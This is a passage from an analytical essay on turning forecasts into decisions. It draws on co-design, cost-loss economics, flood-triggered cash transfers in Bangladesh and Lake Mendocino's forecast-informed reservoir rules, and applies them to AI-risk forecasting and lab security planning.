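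Much of the strongest criticism came from this one person, who also saw uses for the forecasts in planning. Verkade (2019), reviewing the paper before publication, noted that the interviews recorded the views of a few individuals at one moment, and asked for more analysis to support the recommendations. Six interviews can reveal a worry that the designers had missed, but not how common it is. Arnal and colleagues recommend that a panel of officers from every area help design the new displays, and that forecasters and officers agree on how to turn a probability into a decision, so that the warning officer isn't solely responsible for it. They also want the agency to prepare councils and the public. In Virginia the people who received the email also ran the oxygen equipment, but in England the forecast passes through several people, so a display that suits the first officer may not help the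 last one.

### Objections

Co-design takes a long time. FLARE's team worked closely with its managers for years, and farmers and scientists in south-west Nebraska have been developing their groundwater models together since the 1970s. AI may change before the process is finished, but much of the work carries over. The South Australian team reused FLARE's software and method and mainly had to work out the local inflow and choices. Forecasters can also show users an early, rough version, which according to Carey and colleagues may make users more willing to rely on the forecast later. As AI models improve, forecasters could keep the same format and schedule and change the threshold in the question.

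Co-design also tends to serve the people who already take part in it. The managers of one water authority shaped FLARE, but the households that drink the water did not. Cash and colleagues' third condition addresses this problem, and their Nebraska case offers a partial remedy. The people who ran the modelling there answered to several groups, including voters and state agencies, and new groups could join as issues such as pollution from hog farms came up. Such arrangements work better where the people affected already have an organisation to represent them. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* similarly finds that regional hubs for satellite data services gained legitimacy from being placed inside respected local institutions. Hardly anyone represents the people whom a leak of a dangerous AI model might harm, so the problem is severe for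 a forecast that a lab designs with its own staff.

A third worry is that forecasters who work closely with users will tell them what they want to hear. Cash and colleagues accept that involving decision makers can make a forecast less credible if outsiders suspect political influence. In Nebraska the participants agreed on the limits of the scientists' role, and outside scientists reviewed the work. A similar division would let users choose the event and the lead time while only the forecasters set the probability. FLARE maintains this division almost automatically, because the percentage comes from counting model runs and the software saves every forecast. The water authority paid for part of the research, but it could not easily have changed the percentage.

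Most AI forecasts come from human judgment, and forecasters can shift a probability because of who will read it, as in the 1972 survey of US weather forecasters. AI forecasters could guard against this by recording their probabilities before users comment and keeping the record. The choice of question can also bias the result, since a lab that fears a damaging answer may prefer to ask about an unlikely event. Giving an outsider the right to add questions would help prevent this.

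### Two attempts with AI forecasts

In February 2026 the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting opened a competition to turn forecasts about AI into government advice. Its forecasters wrote and explained five forecasts about events in the next 18 to 24 months, covering AI systems that act on their own, jobs in UK finance and IT, a possible AI market bubble, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted biological threats. Entrants chose one and wrote a few pages as if advising a Secretary of State. They had to set out up to three options, which could include doing nothing, give the costs and risks of each, and recommend one. They could disagree with the forecast if they explained why.

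The organiser received 29 entries, which were graded by judges with backgrounds in fields such as national security, energy and AI policy. The entries it singled out included advice on India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market and on UK doctrine for autonomous weapons. According to the Swift Centre's account of the results, an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation, and most AI policy work stops long before that stage. The centre planned to help the best entrants reach decision makers, but its account doesn't mention any decision that changed as a result.

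The competition tested the useful skill of turning a forecast into advice, but it was not co-design, because the Swift Centre chose the events before any entrant had chosen a decision, and the Secretary of State was imaginary. The organiser describes policy work as predicting what will probably happen and how an intervention would change it. To make the second prediction, an adviser needs one probability with the intervention and another without it, as the managers in Virginia had for their oxygen equipment.

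A 2023 workshop run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, did produce such pairs. Over two days, about 20 AI experts, policy experts and professional forecasters worked from four scenarios for 2030, including one in which society has agreed to limit AI and one in which humanity is extinct. They ranked the developments that might lead to each scenario, matched them with possible US policies and agreements between labs, and wrote forecast questions. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned against treating the answers as authoritative.

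One question was about AI agents that improve the software around themselves by calling their own model. Participants put the chance of this at 90% if the government did not restrict such calls and 67% if it did. They gave the restriction a 7% chance of becoming law by 2027. A campaigner who takes these figures at face value can use them to estimate the effect of lobbying. For example, raising the chance of the law from 7% to 17% would lower the chance of self-improvement by a tenth of the 23-point gap, or 2.3 points.

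But the 23 points can't be attributed to the law alone. FLARE's two oxygen forecasts start from the same lake and differ only in whether the equipment is on. A world in which Congress has restricted AI may differ from today's in other ways, for instance because an accident has frightened people. The participants expected an accident to make restrictions more likely. They gave limits on computing power a 30% chance by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% otherwise. FLARE's managers could also check one of the two forecasts within days, whereas the workshop's questions ran for years. Metaculus wanted the project to support US policymakers, but it lists none among the participants.

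### Questions for a lab's security chief

Suppose a lab's safety framework calls for stronger protection of its models once one of them can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. A forecaster meets the lab's security chief on 1 January 2027, before writing any questions. The answers in this example are invented.

| Question | Answer | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| What would you do if you knew a model was close to the threshold? | Move the model files to a separate, better-guarded computing centre | The decision |
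| How long would that take? | Nine months, mostly waiting for equipment | The shortest useful lead time |
| When does the danger begin? | When the trained model exists, because someone could steal it | The event includes unreleased models |
| What result would convince you? | A pass on our hacking test, confirmed by outside testers | How to settle the question |
| What else could the company change? | The training run planned for spring could wait six months | The scenarios to compare |
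| When do you decide, and who has to agree? | At the quarterly budget meeting, with the finance chief | The schedule and the readers |
| What may the forecasters see and publish? | Test scores in confidence; the final percentage goes to the regulator | The evidence and the archive |

The third answer rules out many public AI forecasts, because they concern models that companies have released. The second and sixth answers set the date. If the chief orders the equipment at the January meeting, it will be ready on 1 October 2027, but if she waits for the April meeting, it will be ready on 1 January 2028. Waiting would therefore leave the files less protected for the last three months of 2027, which matters only if a dangerous model exists by the end of that year. The forecaster needs to estimate the chance that, before 1 January 2028, the lab will have trained a model, released or not, that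 passes the lab's hacking test, with outside testers confirming the result.

Based on the experience in Virginia, the forecaster would bring two or three drafts of this question to a second meeting rather than ask the chief to write one. The forecaster should also show a draft to someone outside the lab, such as the regulator, who may object that the lab could delay a pass by delaying the test. A fixed testing date would address that objection.

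The chief would then get two percentages before each budget meeting, one for a training run in spring and one for the same run six months later. The forecasters would need to assume that the lab had postponed the run for an ordinary reason, such as a shortage of chips. If they assumed that the lab had postponed it because of alarming early results, the second percentage would reflect those results as well as the effect of waiting.

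## Value: when a forecast improves a decision

A security chief who receives two percentages before a budget meeting still has to decide how high they must be to justify ordering the equipment. That threshold depends on what the equipment costs and how much harm a theft would do, so more accurate percentages alone won't settle it. Meteorologists have a simple rule for combining a forecast with these factors, and a way to measure how much the forecast benefits its user.

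### Consistency, quality and value

Allan Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. It has *consistency* if it matches what the forecaster believes, *quality* if it matches what happens, and *value* if decision makers do better with it than they would without it.

Consistency affects the other two. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of a flood is 30% but publishes 10% to avoid alarming people. A shop owner who would put up barriers at 20% then doesn't put them up. In the 1972 survey, some US forecasters admitted to similar shifts.

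A forecast's quality also doesn't always match its value. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a meteorologists' guide to scoring forecasts, gives two examples. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is almost always right but helps almost nobody. A model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores badly on most standard measures, yet a forecaster could use it to warn the region.

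Forecasts can even become more accurate without helping the people who use them. In *Complex relationship between seasonal streamflow forecast skill and value in reservoir operations*, Turner, Bennett and colleagues (2017) varied the skill of river-flow forecasts to see how much reservoir operations would benefit. More skill did not reliably bring more value, mainly because the reservoirs stored enough water for long periods that a better forecast made no difference. Accuracy mattered in severe droughts, when operators had critical decisions to make. A forecaster could therefore raise the average score by improving forecasts for ordinary years without helping operators.

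The same thing can happen with a single probability. If the shop owner puts up barriers whenever the chance of a flood exceeds 10%, it makes no difference to her whether the forecaster says 60% or 90%. A better forecast helps her only if it moves the probability from one side of 10% to the other.

### The cost-loss rule

Her 10% comes from comparing the cost of putting up the barriers with the average loss from leaving them down. Putting them up costs *C*, whether or not the river floods. If she leaves them down and the river floods, she loses *L*. When the chance of a flood is *p*, leaving them down therefore costs her *p* × *L* on average. Putting them up is cheaper when *C* is less than *p* × *L*, which means *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. This fraction is her *cost-loss ratio*. If the barriers cost 10,000 and an unprotected flood costs 100,000, the ratio is 0.1, and she should act when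 the chance of a flood is above 10%.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. If it floods only 5% of the time when the forecaster says 15%, the shop owner has to correct the forecast to 5% before comparing it with her ratio.

Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to work by Anders Ångström in 1922 and lists the few ratios that researchers have estimated for real businesses. The estimates are all low: about 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A raisin grower with a ratio of 0.03 should protect her crop when the chance of rain is 5%, although the protection will prove unnecessary 19 times out of 20.

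### A worked example

*Relative economic value* measures how much of the possible benefit a forecast delivers. Richardson, who published the measure in 2000, compares a user's average costs with only the base rate, with the real forecast, and with a perfect forecast. Relative value is the saving from the real forecast divided by the saving from a perfect one, with both savings measured against using the base rate alone. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than the base rate, and negative for one that leaves the user worse off.

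Suppose a river floods in 2% of years. A forecaster warns before 80% of the floods, and also warns in 5% of the years without a flood.

1. With no forecast, the shop owner can protect every year, which costs 10,000, or never, which costs 2% of 100,000, or 2,000 a year on average. She never protects and pays 2,000.
2. With a perfect forecast she protects only in flood years, which costs 2% of 10,000, or 200 a year.
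3. With the real forecast she protects when she gets a warning. A warning comes before a flood in 1.6% of years (80% of 2%) and in a dry year in 4.9% (5% of 98%). She therefore pays 10,000 in 6.5% of years, or 650 a year on average. The forecaster misses a flood in the other 0.4% of years, which adds 400. The total is 1,050.

The real forecast saves her 950 a year and a perfect one would save 1,800, so its relative value is about 0.53. Following the warnings nearly halves her costs, even though roughly three in four are false.

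Suppose a neighbour owns a warehouse and would lose 1,000,000 in a flood. The barriers cost the same, so her cost-loss ratio is 0.01, which is below the base rate of 2%. Without a forecast she protects every year and pays 10,000. With the warnings she pays the same 650 for barriers and loses 4,000 to missed floods, a total of 4,650. Her relative value is 0.55, almost the same as the shop owner's, but she saves 5,350 a year instead of 950. She uses the forecast to decide when she can safely go without the barriers, while the shop owner uses it to decide when to put them up.

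The table adds three more users, all with barriers costing 10,000. Costs are yearly averages.

| Loss in an unprotected flood | Cost-loss ratio | No forecast | Following the warnings | Perfect forecast | Relative value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 0.4 | 500 | 750 | 200 | −0.83 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 2,000 | 1,050 | 200 | 0.53 |
| 500,000 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 2,650 | 200 | 0.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 4,650 | 200 | 0.55 |
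| 5,000,000 | 0.002 | 10,000 | 20,650 | 200 | −1.09 |

Richardson shows that the value always peaks where the ratio equals the base rate, and that the peak equals the share of floods the forecaster catches minus the share of dry years in which she warns, here 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. The users at either end of the table would do better to ignore the warnings. After a warning, the chance of a flood is about 25% (1.6 divided by 6.5), too low to justify the barriers for someone who stands to lose only 25,000. Without a warning, the chance is still about 0.4%, too high for someone who stands to lose 5,000,000 to go without them.

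### Probabilities and verdicts

The forecaster in the example chose the flood probability at which she would warn, and her choice suited only some of the users. If she gave them the probabilities, the others could choose their own thresholds. Suppose she knows that the years without a warning fall into two equal groups, with a flood chance of 0.06% in one and 0.8% in the other, but her yes-or-no warning doesn't distinguish them. Given the probabilities, the owner with 5,000,000 at stake could leave the barriers down in the safer group, which would cut her average cost from 10,000 a year to about 6,700.

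Real forecasts show the same pattern. Richardson compared ECMWF's single and ensemble forecasts of more than a millimetre of rain five days ahead in the winter of 2001/02. The single forecast gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but nothing to users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble was worth more at every ratio and helped a much wider range of users. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) compared a 14-run US ensemble with a single, more detailed run. The single run was better one day ahead for users with ratios between about 0.2 and 0.5, but from five days ahead virtually all users did better with the ensemble.

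A public service has to send out the probability because, as Zhu and colleagues note, forecasters know little or nothing about most users' ratios. FLARE's team could perhaps have learned one water authority's ratio and sent it tailored warnings instead. Murphy found in earlier work that probabilities kept their advantage over yes-or-no forecasts at most or all ratios, even when they were moderately miscalibrated.

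An average score can hide this value. Richardson reports that the ECMWF ensemble's forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of occasions, had a skill of only 0.06 on a standard measure that amounts to averaging relative value over all ratios from 0 to 1. For users with ratios near the base rate, their relative value was around 0.6. Many of the AI events that worry governments are also rare, and forecasts of them could score poorly on average yet be useful to someone with a lot to lose.

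One AI forecast can therefore justify different actions. Suppose forecasters put the chance that a lab will train a dangerous model next year at 5%. A regulator with a ratio of 0.01 for requiring more incident reports should require them, while one with a ratio of 0.3 for halting the training run should let it continue. A forecaster who reports the risk only as "high" or "low" has chosen a single threshold for both regulators.

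### The rule's premises and irreversible harm

The shop owner knows her costs, faces the same decision every year, gets full protection from the barriers and can survive a flood. Decisions about AI may meet none of these conditions, especially when the harm is irreversible, as when someone steals a model and nobody can recall the copies.

Users often don't know their costs and losses, and Zhu and colleagues point out that a loss of life has no dollar figure. Richardson instead asks users about their preferences. The security chief, for example, would say whether she would rather pay for the safer computing centre or accept a 1% chance of a theft, and then a 5% chance. The probability at which she can't choose is her threshold. The rule still works with this threshold, and she never has to put a price on the theft.

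A harder problem is that the chief may not be the person who suffers the loss. In an invented example, the computing centre costs the lab 20 million dollars, and a theft would cost the lab 200 million dollars in lost business and do 4 billion dollars of damage to other people. The lab's ratio of cost to loss is 0.1, but society's is about 0.005. A lab and a regulator could therefore agree on a forecast of, say, 3% and still disagree about whether to act.

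The rule minimises an average over repeated decisions, but the threshold still makes sense for an owner who faces the decision only once, because they can compare a certain cost with the chance of a loss. Relative value is harder to apply, because it depends on how often the forecaster caught past events, and an unprecedented harm has no past cases. Jarman and Smith (2012) discuss a milder case, hurricane forecasts, and argue that imperfect forecasts can be valuable long before anyone can show statistically that they have skill. A user who can tolerate some risk need not wait decades for the proof. This is a reason to use AI forecasts early, but it does not help users tell which ones are valuable.

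Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* extends the model to users who stop complying after too many false alarms. In the simplest version, the share of people who heed a warning equals the forecaster's probability threshold for issuing it, so one person in ten responds to a forecaster who warns at 10%. Under that assumption, the best warning threshold for a group with a ratio of 0.1 is about 59%. People are unlikely to be so unforgiving, but the calculation shows how far lost trust could raise the threshold. A lab that carries out its own safety measures has more control over compliance than a forecaster who has to persuade a town.

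Few AI safety measures protect completely. The rule still works if the user divides the cost by only the part of the loss that the measure would prevent. If the barriers stop only half the damage, the shop owner's threshold rises from 10% to 20%. A lab that protects its own model may prevent only part of the harm if a rival releases a similar one a few months later. The preventable part also shrinks with delay, and is zero once someone has stolen the model's files. For irreversible harms, the threshold therefore depends on when the user acts. A measure may be worth taking early at a 2% probability of harm but not a year later, even at 50%.

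The last premise, that the user can bear the loss, fails most seriously. Suppose the shop owner's entire wealth is 110,000, so a flood would leave her with 10,000. If she cares about proportional changes in her wealth, so that halving it is equally bad whether she is rich or poor, her threshold for acting falls from 10% to about 4%. Richardson thinks most users are probably risk-averse in this way and should act at lower probabilities than their ratios suggest.

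With a loss as large as human extinction, the ratio of cost to loss is so close to zero that the rule justifies almost any protective measure at almost any probability. It would even justify two measures that work against each other, such as pausing AI development and speeding it up to get ahead of a reckless rival, so it no longer helps anyone choose. The rule also depends on very low probabilities, which forecasters estimate worst. Zhu and colleagues' 14-run ensemble had negative value for users with very low ratios, because the smallest nonzero chance it could represent was one in 14. People who forecast by judgment can give a probability of 0.1% or 0.01%, but for an unprecedented event nobody can check which is closer. A decision maker could instead set a maximum acceptable probability and look for the cheapest measures that keep the risk below it. She would still need the forecast, but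 would no longer have to put a price on the catastrophe.

### The 2026 dispute

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026) appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The writer, formerly the top-ranked forecaster on the site Manifold, sees no clear case of "demonstrably better decisions" from forecasting, while other causes have produced results such as the roughly 200,000 lives saved by one malaria charity. He estimates that the movement's funders have spent nearly 100 million dollars on forecasting, and argues that most of it went to platforms, tools and research instead of forecasts on important questions. He suspects that forecasting feels productive because it is an enjoyable game.

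The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, answered in a comment, in which he declared his interest. He said that the institute had advised senior US national security officials and that its work had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models, but that he could not publish most of the details. In his clearest public example, Coefficient Giving, a large funder, invited proposals for better benchmarks. He said that findings from the institute's 2022 tournament partly inspired this call, which cites the tournament. Forecasters in the tournament expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. The tournament also showed that progress on those benchmarks had little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. The chief executive also listed citations in the *International AI Safety Report* and the press.

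These are different kinds of evidence under Murphy's definition. A citation shows that someone read the forecast. The benchmark call is a decision that a forecast helped to change, though it doesn't show that the money was better spent. Advice to AI companies could be the most valuable, but outsiders can't check it, and the institute's funders, who have seen the details, are not neutral judges of their own grants. The chief executive conceded that the impact so far was well short of what he had hoped for, and that fitting forecasts of policy effects to decision makers' needs was still a big challenge. The writer's demand for visible results also puts this kind of work at a disadvantage, since nobody can see the bad decision that a forecast prevented. Research institutes that publish for the public have the same difficulty, and the chief executive thinks they are the fairer comparison.

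Some people who sell or fund forecasting partly agreed with the critic. A Founders Pledge employee wrote in the same discussion that he knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 63% forecast than on a 65% one. By the cost-loss rule, only a user whose threshold for acting lies between those two probabilities would do so. When he looked into a grant for a forecasting team at a security think tank, almost everyone he spoke to valued the process, such as writing useful questions and bringing disagreements into the open, more than the forecasts.

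*Why forecasting fails decision makers*, by the Swift Centre's executive director, a former UK Treasury official, reports that most of the dozens of policy officials he asked about big forecasting reports laughed and said they had no time to read them. Some government ministers he worked with could not read a graph properly. He thinks a probability is most useful when two people in a meeting discover that their estimates differ by 40 percentage points. That would be value in Murphy's sense even if both estimates were poor. He has a commercial interest here, because his organisation earns its income from this sort of work.

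Weather services have had trouble proving their value too. In *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, Doswell and Brooks argued in the late 1990s that the United States was poorly equipped to set its forecasting budget, because the link between accuracy and value was too complicated to work out from theory. They wanted forecasters to work more closely with users and measure the benefits directly. Such measurement has barely begun for AI forecasts. A researcher with the Social Science Prediction Platform wrote in the 2026 discussion that she knew of no randomised trials testing whether forecasts change decisions, and that she was working on one.

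A lab could collect some evidence without a trial. Before each quarterly meeting, the security chief would write down whether she intended to order the equipment, then read the forecast and record what she decided. After three years, the twelve pairs of entries would show how often the forecast had changed her mind, but not whether she was right to change it.

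## Triggers: agreeing in advance to act on a forecast

A security chief who writes down her intention before each budget meeting still has to decide again every quarter, under whatever pressure the company faces that week. Instead, she and the finance chief could agree in January that if the forecast chance of a dangerous model within nine months passes 10%, she will order the equipment from money the company has already set aside. They would then not need to reopen the argument when the forecast arrives.

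Such a trigger has five pieces:

- a measurable event, such as a pass on the lab's hacking test that outside testers confirm
- a lead time at least as long as the action takes
- a probability above which people act
- an action that a particular person or office can carry out
- money or authority that someone has already granted

A trigger tends to fail when people need it if part of the arrangement, such as money or authority, is missing. A relief agency with a good forecast but no money has to appeal to donors, and the flood may come before the money arrives. A dam operator with a good forecast but no authority to act on it has to follow the existing rules. Humanitarian agencies call their version of this arrangement "anticipatory action" and usually divide it into a forecast-based trigger, an action plan and prearranged finance.

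### Fixing the event at a river gauge

Flood services have to define "a bad flood" as a water level at a particular gauge. They can use the government's *danger level*, which marks where trouble starts. It is 19.5 metres at the Bahadurabad gauge on the Jamuna, as the Brahmaputra is known in Bangladesh. They can also choose a level by its *return period*, the average time between floods of that size or larger. A five-year flood has about a 20% chance of happening in any one year. The return period shows how often a fund tied to the level should expect to pay.

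Neither number measures the harm that relief agencies care about, which is hunger, drowned animals and lost crops. Nobody can measure that harm quickly enough to release money, so the agencies use a gauge reading as a proxy because it is available within hours and is the same for everyone.

The 2020 monsoon flood showed how rough a proxy one river gauge can be for local flooding. Forecasters expected the river to peak at Bahadurabad on 17 July, but satellite images put the most common local peak on 22 July, and some villages did not peak until early August. In a later survey of households that were not due any early relief money, 87% reported water at or above floor level, so roughly one in eight escaped it. All the surveyed households lived in districts where the same gauge triggered payments. A lab's hacking test is also a rough proxy for a real attack, since a model could pass the test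 and never harm anyone.

### Relief money before the flood

The United Nations tried out anticipatory action on the Jamuna that summer. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage trigger, with both stages based on the five-year flood at Bahadurabad.

The readiness stage required a ten-day forecast, from the Global Flood Awareness System or Bangladesh's own forecasting centre, with a probability above 50% that the flow would exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days in a row. The agencies equated this flow with a river level of 20.35 metres, 0.85 metres above the danger level. The release stage required a five-day forecast that the river would pass 20.35 metres. Pople and colleagues mention no probability for this stage, so it seems to have used a yes-or-no forecast.

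When forecasts met the readiness condition on 4 July, the World Food Programme (WFP) chose the areas to help and began phoning people on existing lists of poor households to check their details. It reached 38,000 of the 40,000 on its list. Its callers asked about mobile-money accounts but did not mention a flood. When the forecast met the release condition on 11 July, WFP was committed to paying. It sent the first transfers on 14 July and eventually paid 23,434 households 4,500 taka each, about two weeks' spending on food. The money came from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, which had agreed in advance to provide it. In the 2019 flood, cash from the same fund arrived about 100 days after the peak.

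The first payments took three of the five days between release and the forecast flood. WFP could not also have made the calls in that time. It sent some payments on 30 July, after the river had peaked at the gauge.

### What the payments achieved

Pople and colleagues could not assign the money at random in an emergency, but the way WFP paid gave them a comparison group. To save time, WFP paid through a single mobile-money company, bKash. Households with a working bKash account got the cash, while households on the same lists whose accounts were dormant, blocked or wrongly recorded did not. Ten to 12 weeks after the payments, the researchers phoned 6,803 households that had received the cash and 2,235 that had not.

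| Outcome | Not selected for payment | Selected for payment |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Lost small livestock | 31% | 28% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, out of 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

These effects are modest. The paid households did not borrow significantly less or earn significantly more, and the adults' diets were not significantly better. A second survey, of about 1,400 households in December, found a larger effect. In the unpaid households, 29% remembered an adult going a whole day without food during the flood, compared with about 11% of the paid ones. These answers rely on memories from five months earlier, though few people would forget such a day. By December, children in both groups were eating about equally well, but adults were eating better in the paid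 households.

The comparison depends on the assumption that having a working bKash account was a matter of luck. Almost every household had some kind of mobile wallet, and the two groups had similar housing, family size and phone use. The paid households had slightly more schooling. The researchers had no data on income or wealth from before the flood, so they can't rule out that people who kept an account in order were also better at coping with floods. Among households without schooling, the welfare gains were similar, but the effects on preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically significant. The table also probably understates the effects, because about 12% of the "unpaid" group said they had received WFP money and 8% of the "paid" group said they had not. If those answers are right, the true effect of a payment is about a quarter larger than the table shows.

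Whether paying early mattered is harder to show, because the study compares early cash with no cash, not with later cash. Within the group paid on 14 July, Pople and colleagues compared households whose villages flooded sooner and later. Each extra day of notice was associated with slightly better results for children's meals and life satisfaction, but neither result remained statistically significant after they adjusted for the number of outcomes tested. An earlier version, *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021), presented the benefit of an extra day with more confidence and also reported cheaper borrowing, which the 2026 article does not find.

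Another evaluation in Bangladesh, unlike this one, compared people who received early cash with people who received only the regular aid after a flood. Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods* reports that those who received early cash did not borrow less and were more likely to be unable to work for a long time afterwards. The payment may have been too small to change much.

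The case for the 2020 trigger therefore rests mostly on the 100 days. The choice that summer was between paying households in July and paying them in the autumn, and those paid in July were better off in the meantime. A fund that could pay within a week of any flood, without a forecast, might have achieved much of the same, but it could not have helped people move their animals beforehand. The study also doesn't show whether people moved them because they had money or because they took the unexpected payment as a sign that a flood was coming.

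### Acting in vain

An agency with a trigger will sooner or later send out money for a flood that doesn't happen. Relief workers call this *acting in vain*, and it happens even when forecasts are calibrated. With calibrated forecasts and a threshold of 50%, fewer than half of all actions will be in vain, because most forecasts that trigger action give a probability above 50%.

An agency has to budget for these payments from the start. The 23,434 payments came to about 1.24 million dollars, at the exchange value of 53 dollars each given in Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers*. If the agency keeps the same trigger for 20 years, it should expect four five-year floods. Suppose it acts before all four, and twice more when no flood follows. The six rounds of payments would cost about 7.5 million dollars, or 370,000 a year, and a third of the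 money would go out in years without a flood. A donor who had budgeted for four floods would run out of money early, perhaps just before a real flood.

The two stages keep this cost down. A false alarm at the readiness stage wastes some staff time on phone calls but leaves the agency with a more accurate list. Because the calls cost little, the cost-loss rule would justify a threshold well below 50% for this stage. The agency waits for the more accurate five-day forecast before taking the expensive step.

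Agencies can also choose actions that do some good even if the forecast event doesn't happen. Pople and colleagues point out that cash paid before a flood that never comes still goes to very poor people, most of whom spend it on food. But an agency that persuades families to sell their animals or leave their homes for a week does them some harm if the river doesn't rise, and a reservoir manager who releases water for a storm that misses cannot recover that water.

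### Lake Mendocino's old rule

Managers of Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California, used to release water in this way routinely. The US Army Corps of Engineers runs the dam for flood control, and a local agency, Sonoma Water, draws on the lake for drinking water, farms and fish. The two purposes conflict because the reservoir needs empty space to catch floods but must be full to best withstand a drought. The compromise was a *guide curve*, which capped the stored water at 68,400 acre-feet in winter and 111,000 in summer. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) If a winter storm raised the lake above the cap, operators released the excess to make room for the next storm, whether or not one was on its way.

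Water years 2012 and 2013 were about equally wet, but the rain fell at different times and left Lake Mendocino at very different levels (Delaney, Mendoza and colleagues, 2019, *Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for Risk Based Reservoir Operations of Lake Mendocino*). Chris Delaney, an engineer at Sonoma Water, began working on an alternative way to operate the reservoir in 2015 as a personal project.

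### A curve of tolerated probability

His method replaces the fixed cap with a limit on risk. Each day it works as follows:

1. The National Weather Service supplies an ensemble of 61 forecasts of the flow into the lake over the next 15 days.
2. A model adds each forecast to the water already in the lake, assuming that operators release no flood water. For each day ahead, it counts how many of the 61 runs take the lake above 111,000 acre-feet.
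3. The model compares that share with the *risk tolerance curve*, which gives the highest acceptable share for each lead time.
4. If the share is too high for any day, the model calculates the release that would bring it back to the limit. It picks the largest such release, within limits that protect towns downstream.

The curve sets the acceptable risk of overfilling the lake, which is zero for the first five days of the forecast and then rises with lead time. Suppose the limit is 20% at day 12, and 6 of the 61 runs show a storm overfilling the lake on that day. That is about 10%, so the operators keep the water. A week later the storm is five days away, and if even one run still shows the lake overfilling, they start releasing water.

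Tolerating more risk at longer lead times makes sense because waiting does little harm. Most storms that look threatening 12 days ahead weaken or miss, and the next day's forecast will be better. But the operators can't wait until the storm arrives, because they need two days to release the extra water, which then takes one to three days to pass Guerneville, the flood-prone town downstream (Talbot and Yeates, 2026, *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations*). They therefore need a good forecast three to five days ahead, and at those lead times the curve sets the risk tolerance at zero. The same reasoning would not suit a lab whose safer computing centre takes nine months to equip, since the lab would have to act while the forecast was still poor.

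### How the researchers chose the curve

Somebody had to decide how much risk to accept. CW3E's *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multi‐Purpose Reservoir* (2020) summarises the study; CW3E is a weather research centre at the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. The study's supporting information, by Delaney, Hartman and colleagues, explains the choice. They first simulated 26 years of operating the lake with perfect foresight. For each simulated day they recorded the risk that the real ensemble forecasts would have shown at every lead time, which gave them 1,772 different candidate curves. They then ran the lake under each candidate and scored it:

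*J* = (*S* + *Q*) × *NoSpill*

*S* runs from 0 for the candidate that left the least water in the lake on 10 May, the end of the flood season, to 1 for the one that left the most. *Q* runs from 0 for the candidate with the most flood water at Hopland, a town downstream, to 1 for the one with the least. *NoSpill* is 1 if the lake never overflowed its emergency spillway during the simulation and 0 if it did, so a single overflow cancels any gain in stored water. Delaney and colleagues included this term because the operators they talked to strongly disliked using the spillway, and because the dam's designers meant the lake to reach it only in a one-in-50-year flood.

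Compared with the old rules, the chosen curve left 33% more water in the lake on 10 May in the median year, without a marked change in how often places downstream flooded. But this result comes from a simulation of the same 26 years that the researchers used to pick the curve. To check whether the curve was overfitted, meaning that it suited those particular years too closely, they chose a curve using 16 of the years and tested it on the other ten, in five different splits. Three splits produced the same curve, which did well on the years held back. When the 16 years did not include the great flood of February 1986, the resulting curve was much bolder, and the lake overflowed in the test on the other ten. Delaney and colleagues conclude that their curve is probably overfitted and that future work could produce a different one. Even the 1986 flood was smaller than a one-in-50-year event, so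 this record does not show how the curve would perform in a larger flood.

### From the curve to the operating rules

The Corps approved a new operating manual on 8 October 2025, the first of its manuals to formally include forecasts. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Coyote Valley Dam-Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* (2025) proposed letting operators keep up to 11,650 acre-feet of extra water in the space reserved for floods, based on a five-day forecast that gives one figure and no probabilities. Within that space, the Corps' water manager decides what to hold and release, so the manual does not make the curve a binding rule. Sonoma Water runs the ensemble model at least once a day in winter and spring and recommends releases, but the Corps does not have to follow its recommendations.

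The original trigger has therefore become advice that operators are permitted, but not required, to follow. The Corps gave up some of the consistency of a fixed rule, but an operator can still react to a blocked outlet or a faulty gauge.

The manual came after seven years of trials, during which the Corps let operators depart from the old rules for limited periods. In water year 2020, the third driest in 127 years, they stored an extra 11,000 acre-feet, 19% more than they would otherwise have had (Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025)). According to Sonoma Water's *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations*, this water probably kept the lake from running dry in October 2021, and the gain in the first year under the new manual was 20%. These figures come from organisations that developed the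 method, and they depend on an estimate of what the old rules would have left in the lake. There is little doubt that the method saved water, though, because the old rules required operators to release it.

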